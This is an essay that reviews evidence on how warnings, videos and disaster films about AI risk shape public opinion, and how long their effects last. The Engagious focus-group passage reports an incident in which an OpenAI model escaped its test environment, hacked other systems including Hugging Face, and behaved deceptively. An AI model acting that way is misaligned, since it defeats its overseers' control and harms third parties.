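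Answers to questions about policy vary at least as much. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question described it. That 19-point range is far larger than the effect of any warning in the table on average opinion. Some of it reflects real differences between the proposals, since the least popular version was national-security testing of the most capable models.

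### Extinction or everyday harms

If warnings of extinction move people only a little, campaigners might do better to talk about jobs and children, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues they should.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when reminded. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic to them. Finally, people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and a takeover by machines that don't exist yet is hard to relate to. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects. The second reason is also a little unfair to AI 2027, whose month-by-month steps should reduce that error.

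Their direct evidence is a test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The aim was to find which messages would get people to do something like sign a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

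A ranking like this shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. The 18 messages would still have a first and a last place whether all of them would persuade people to act or none would. Nobody in the test read only about extinction or only about jobs and then had the chance to sign a real petition. The test also relied on people's sense of what is compelling, which can be unreliable, as the music argument shows.

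With only three messages per theme, a single message could shift a theme's average. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might also have changed the extinction theme's score.

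Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a lot about employment but rarely connected it with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. They might find a message about jobs compelling but respond by taking a course rather than by acting politically.

The case for focusing on children has some support from outside the test. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the major extinction warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when the press reported on a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This is suggestive, but searches measure curiosity, and a news story about one family differs from an expert statement in many ways besides its subject.

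Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over present harms will lead to legal measures, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, that also help to prevent a catastrophe. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm wouldn't reveal whether it could escape human control, but an agency with the staff and authority to run that test could add a test for escape.

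Another option is to keep talking about catastrophe but use concrete examples. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people listened to a script and used a dial to show their reactions. In July, the script cited warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Talk of future catastrophes no longer struck them as scaremongering.

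That fits the AI Impacts polls, where expert opinion also did poorly, and suggests people may reject extinction warnings as much for lack of an example as for fear of death. But Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it acknowledged in the August version that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The firm also gives no figures for the size of the effect.

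A real incident is better evidence than an invented one, though it may still lead people to misjudge the risk. An escape from a test environment shows that one step in a takeover story can happen, but not that the remaining steps would follow. Someone who hears about the escape in a focus group can't easily tell how far it is from a takeover.

The best message may also depend on what a campaigner wants people to support. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes how 1,200 Americans responded to extinction warnings that differed in emotional tone. Fear was a major driver of support for pausing AI development. For regulation, it seemed even more important to convince people that the rules would work.

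Some measures may win support without any mention of catastrophe. In the first Engagious round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

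## Video and film compared with text, and how long effects last

Researchers have mostly tested written warnings about AI, because text is cheap to produce and easy to vary. A film costs far more, so anyone planning one will want to know whether it changes more minds than an article and whether the change lasts.

### Early tests with AI videos

Alexia Georgiadis compared AI videos with articles in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival. Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults each watched one of three videos or read one of seven articles. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after. Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023) reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

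In the summary, videos also had a statistically significant advantage of 4.8 points over articles. If that is the difference between the two average increases, estimates rose by about 10 points after a video and 5 after an article.

But the videos and articles also differed in content. One video showed Elon Musk's warnings, another came from the YouTuber PewDiePie, and the third was a CNN report about Stephen Hawking. The articles included a 500-word explainer from Vox and opinion pieces from newspapers. All three Dutch-language items were articles, so differences between Dutch and American participants may have affected the comparison too.

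The CNN report seemed especially effective, which one reader of the results attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect, and that most of the CNN report was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker and a very smooth speaker. Perhaps Barrat would have been just as persuasive in audio alone.

The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the second set of questions immediately, when they could easily guess what the researcher hoped to see. This is a particular problem for the study's other measure, in which participants listed three events that might wipe out humanity. Georgiadis counted a success whenever someone added AI to the list or moved it up. On average 40 percent did, but someone who has just read about AI killing everyone may name it only because it's fresh in their mind. She also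 counted people who moved AI down as showing no effect, so random changes could only make the material look better.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more media items, each on 50 Americans. The largest increase, 11 points, followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. The closest to a fair comparison of video and text was between a video and an article that both came from Fox News. Estimates of the risk of extinction rose by about 8 points after the video and 4 after the article. But concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 after the video and 0.9 after the article, and each led about 30 percent of people to rank AI higher on their list. The median estimate moved little in either group, so a few very large increases may explain the video's larger average effect.

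Outlets that participants trusted more also tended to get better results, though their articles and videos differed in many other ways.

Between the two rounds, the share of people who named AI as a threat before seeing anything rose from 6.9 to 12.3 percent. (The write-up gives this increase as 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.) The rise may be partly because the second round included no Dutch participants and partly because ChatGPT had brought AI into the news. Few people listed AI among the threats to human survival at the time, so the same videos might have less effect now that more people have heard the argument.

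### The same message as video and text

A fairer comparison has to keep the words the same. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) did this with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips: 48 political advertisements in the first experiment and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 in the second. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing.

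The researchers asked participants whether the event in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public college should be free. They also asked whether participants agreed with the message. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (SD).

| Outcome and comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video vs transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
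| Agreement with the message: video vs transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: transcript vs nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share it: video vs transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more: video vs transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Compared with text, video made people noticeably more confident that what they were learning about was real, but only slightly more likely to agree with it. The difference in agreement was 0.08 SD, which means the average viewer agreed more strongly than about 53 percent of readers. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 SD requires about 1,600 people in each group, so the Fox News comparison, with 50 in each, had almost no chance of detecting one that small.

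In the first experiment, participants also rated the topic's importance relative to other issues. Compared with seeing nothing, the videos raised this rating by 0.15 SD and the transcripts by 0.11 SD, so text alone produced most of the videos' effect. Wittenberg and colleagues add that a transcript is a dull way to present an argument, so a well-written article might come even closer to video.

These results apply better to documentaries about AI than to fiction. Someone who watches the head of an AI company admit he is afraid will probably be more certain that he said it than someone who reads the quotation, but not much more likely to share his fear. A fictional takeover hasn't happened, so footage can't confirm it. The clips were also short, whereas a feature film has two hours, a score and characters to absorb its audience. Researchers have studied the effects of such films but haven't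 compared them with text versions.

### A nuclear war on television

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties, hoping to win supporters, while conservatives predicted mass hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and doctors in one anti-nuclear group cleared their schedules for the next day.

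The telephone lines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some taken before it and some after. The surveys found no change in views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war, but a rise in support for President Reagan, whose policies the film's admirers hoped to discredit. Overpeck mentions another poll in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching.

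Reagan's secretary of state went on ABC right after the film and said that its horrors were the reason for the government's policy. That may have helped Reagan. A film that shows a disaster without showing how to prevent it leaves viewers to decide that for themselves. Someone who watches an AI takeover could conclude that everyone should stop building powerful AI, or could just as easily conclude that America must build it before China.

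Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war, less keen to survive one, and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet people, especially those who had watched, were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities.

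The two studies' results may differ because one measured mainly opinions on weapons and war, and the other feelings and intentions. Each study's first survey also took place at a different time. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had been reading about the film for weeks, so it may already have influenced people who were surveyed before it aired.

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who hadn't seen the film, which makes its effect hard to measure. If newspaper coverage of the film and arguments about it at work changed the minds of people who didn't watch it, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate its effect. But comparing everyone's views before and after the film also picks up the effects of Cold War tensions that autumn.

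Opinion surveys also don't measure a film's effect on a single powerful viewer. Reagan later wrote that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed", although Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy.

### A sudden ice age

In the 2004 Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age almost overnight. For *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 people in six German cities as they entered the cinema and again as they left. The share who called climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 percent, although the researchers had expected the film to make it seem more probable.

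Most of those who changed their answer moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose slightly, from 9 to 11 percent. The researchers suggest that viewers had expected slow warming, found the sudden ice age hard to believe, and became less sure of climate change itself. Even so, fewer viewers agreed after the film that the science was too uncertain to justify action yet (20 percent, down from 25 percent before it).

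Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found a similar combination among 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England. Their concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 SD. But their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetimes fell slightly, from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. They also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which suggests that part of the film's effect was a general unease about the environment.

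A film about an AI takeover could have the same mixed effect. Viewers might leave more uneasy about AI but less likely to expect a takeover, because they now associate the word with a scene they found ridiculous.

Knowledge can also get worse while support for action grows. *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes a survey by Andrew Balmford and his colleagues at Cambridge, who questioned some filmgoers before *The Day After Tomorrow* and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but understood the science less well. However, the two groups may already have differed before the film.

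Everyone in these studies had chosen to see the film. In Germany, 36 percent said that an interest in climate was one of their reasons. In Norwich only 5 percent did, while 74 percent had liked the trailer. The probability estimates fell in both places, so an unusual interest in climate among the audience probably doesn't explain the drop. Prior interest is harder to rule out as an explanation for the Harvard results, because the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had come for a discussion of AI and extinction.

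For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz used two national surveys of Americans, one a week before the film's release and the other four weeks after. He compared people who had seen the film with people who hadn't, and concluded that it had a considerable impact on how viewers perceived the risk of global warming. But people who chose to see the film may already have had different views. Both groups expressed a lot of concern about global warming but less active worry, which Leiserowitz suggests is one reason they gave the issue a low priority. People may also give AI risk a low priority because they are concerned about it but don't actively worry.

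### Science fiction and killer robots

Films have shown dangerous machines for decades, so few viewers come to a new AI film without such images in mind. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether those images affect opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They published their experiment, which used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority.

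The researchers asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

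People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter conclude that such films affect only devoted fans. That goes a little too far, because the fans weren't randomly assigned to watch science fiction and may have disliked autonomous weapons for other reasons. The reminder is better evidence because the researchers varied the order of the questions, but its effect appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common.

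The experiment also tested the effect of thinking about films rather than of having seen them. If nearly everyone in the sample already knew *The Terminator*, its influence on their opinions would be present in both halves, and comparing the two couldn't reveal it.

Watching a film can make machines seem less strange. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward than people who watched a different film. Those with a clearer understanding also tended to associate the robots more closely with themselves. So the effect of a film about AI may depend a good deal on whether the machine is the villain.

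### How long an effect lasts

People might remember what they learned from a film for years, but the fear it caused usually fades sooner, as daily life takes over. Psychologists have also described a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember its claims but forget why they distrusted it. A viewer who dismissed an AI takeover scene as unrealistic could, in principle, find it more plausible a month later.

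Georgiadis didn't question her participants again. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but doesn't say over what period. If half lasted here, 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain.

The period matters because a single follow-up can't show what happens next. Suppose a film raises worry by 8 points, and 4 points remain after four weeks. If the effect keeps halving every four weeks, after 24 weeks only

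8 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.1

points are left, too little for any ordinary survey to find. But if half the original increase was a passing mood and the other half was a lasting change of mind, viewers will still be 4 points more worried. A researcher who stopped at four weeks would get the same result in both cases.

Reusswig and colleagues did the most detailed follow-up to these films, telephoning viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* about four weeks later. They matched 101 of them to both earlier questionnaires. Of the 99 who answered the probability question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 in the telephone interview, so most of the drop remained.

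The answers about cost are a reason to be cautious about this. Before the film, 41 of the roughly 100 people asked thought climate protection would not be all that expensive. The number fell to 29 just afterwards and rose to 52 by the telephone interview. It's hard to see how the film could have caused both changes. Some people may have answered differently because they were speaking to an interviewer instead of filling in a form, or because of something they had read since. The same could be true of their answers about probability. The people interviewed also made up only 9 percent of the original sample and had volunteered their telephone numbers, so they may have cared about the subject more than most.

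Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of their filmgoers a month after the film. Many admitted other matters had soon replaced their concern, and one remarked that "the feelings fade". Several had looked for ways to help, and most of those had settled on recycling more. Some complained that the film had given them no idea what to do.

For *The Day After*, Overpeck cites interviews with a few high-school students six months after the broadcast. One planned to vote with nuclear weapons in mind and thought the film was part of the reason. Another said that he and his friends had tired of the subject within days. These are anecdotes, but they show why an average can mislead. An effect that halves overall may have vanished in most viewers and lasted in the few a campaign needs.

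Text may have more lasting effects than its plainness suggests. Wittenberg and colleagues note that persuasive articles have produced sizeable, lasting changes in policy views, whereas the effects of political advertisements on television tend to be small and brief. But this isn't a fair comparison of text with video, because many of the advertising studies measured support for candidates, and people have firmer opinions about candidates than about policies.

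For a film about AI to lead to action, its effect has to last until viewers vote, write to a politician or join a group. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation. Repeated news about AI could prolong the effect by reminding viewers of the film, but researchers would then find it harder to tell how much of the viewers' concern came from the film itself.

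### The audience of *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on March 27, 2026. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* puts its opening weekend at $646,020 and its total American takings at about $1.27 million. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is

1,270,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 106,000

tickets, or one for every 2,500 American adults. A national poll of 2,000 people in April would probably have included one person who had seen it in a cinema, or nobody. No such poll could have detected its effect, even if it had terrified everyone who went.

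The film has since been released on the streaming services Peacock, on May 15, and Netflix, on September 15, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). Center for Humane Technology, whose founders appear in the film, announces in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people can now watch it. That figure counts everyone with access to the services, not people who have watched the film.

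Even an accurate count of viewers wouldn't show whether the film changed their minds. View counts for YouTube versions of *AI 2027* have the same limitation, since a view can come from someone who left early, had already watched it twice, or already agreed with it. An article that persuades one in a hundred of its ten thousand readers changes 100 minds, which is more than a video with ten million views that persuades no one.

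No published study appears to have measured how *The AI Doc* affects its viewers' opinions, and changes in national opinion since its release are a poor measure of its effect. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), from October, points out that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the release have alarmed people further. Politico's September poll ended on the day the film arrived on Netflix, too early to show any effect of that release.

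*The AI Doc* avoids one weakness that the Norwich filmgoers complained about. The Center for Humane Technology's web page for people who have seen the film, also titled *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a list of policy proposals and a movement to join. If viewers' concern fades within weeks, it makes sense to give them something to do straight away. The page doesn't report how many viewers have acted on these suggestions.

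### Could warnings encourage violence?

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, July 2026) opens with the trailer for *The AI Doc*. Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take extreme action to prevent it, and worries that some will do far more than join a movement.

Abrams's main example is an attack in April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and violence as a way to stop it. He draws further comparisons with the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly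 twenty years, and with the Islamic State, which uses prophecies of the apocalypse to recruit.

These cases show that a violent person can hold apocalyptic beliefs, but not that the beliefs, let alone a film, caused the violence. Abrams gives no evidence that the suspect in the Altman attack had seen *The AI Doc*. The article cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief by itself must be a very weak cause of violence.

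*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) provides stronger evidence for the concern. In its three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violence, could be justified. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, so hopelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation.

Saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it, though. Dystopian stories also often have a hero who fights a cruel government, and readers may be responding more to the hero's example than to the bleak future. An interview documentary has no such hero. A thriller in which the resistance saves humanity by blowing up a data centre would be more like these stories, and more worrying than the documentary.

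Many commentators expected *The Day After* to frighten the public into behaving irrationally, and it is some reassurance that this mostly didn't happen. But surveys of ordinary viewers can't rule out that a film makes a few people violent. If 50 million people watched a film and one in ten million became violent because of it, there would be five attackers, too few for any opinion survey to detect.

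The more basic reply to Abrams is that an alarming warning may be true. If AI does threaten human survival, people need to know that to support laws against it, and keeping quiet to avoid provoking a few violent people could put everyone else in greater danger. Abrams agrees that AI companies must be open about the risks, and asks for facts instead of doom. That is reasonable advice about exaggeration, but it doesn't help someone who has looked at the facts and sincerely believes the danger is extreme. Such a person can still say how uncertain the forecast is, condemn violence, and point to lawful ways to act. It is unknown whether that would have stopped any of the attackers.
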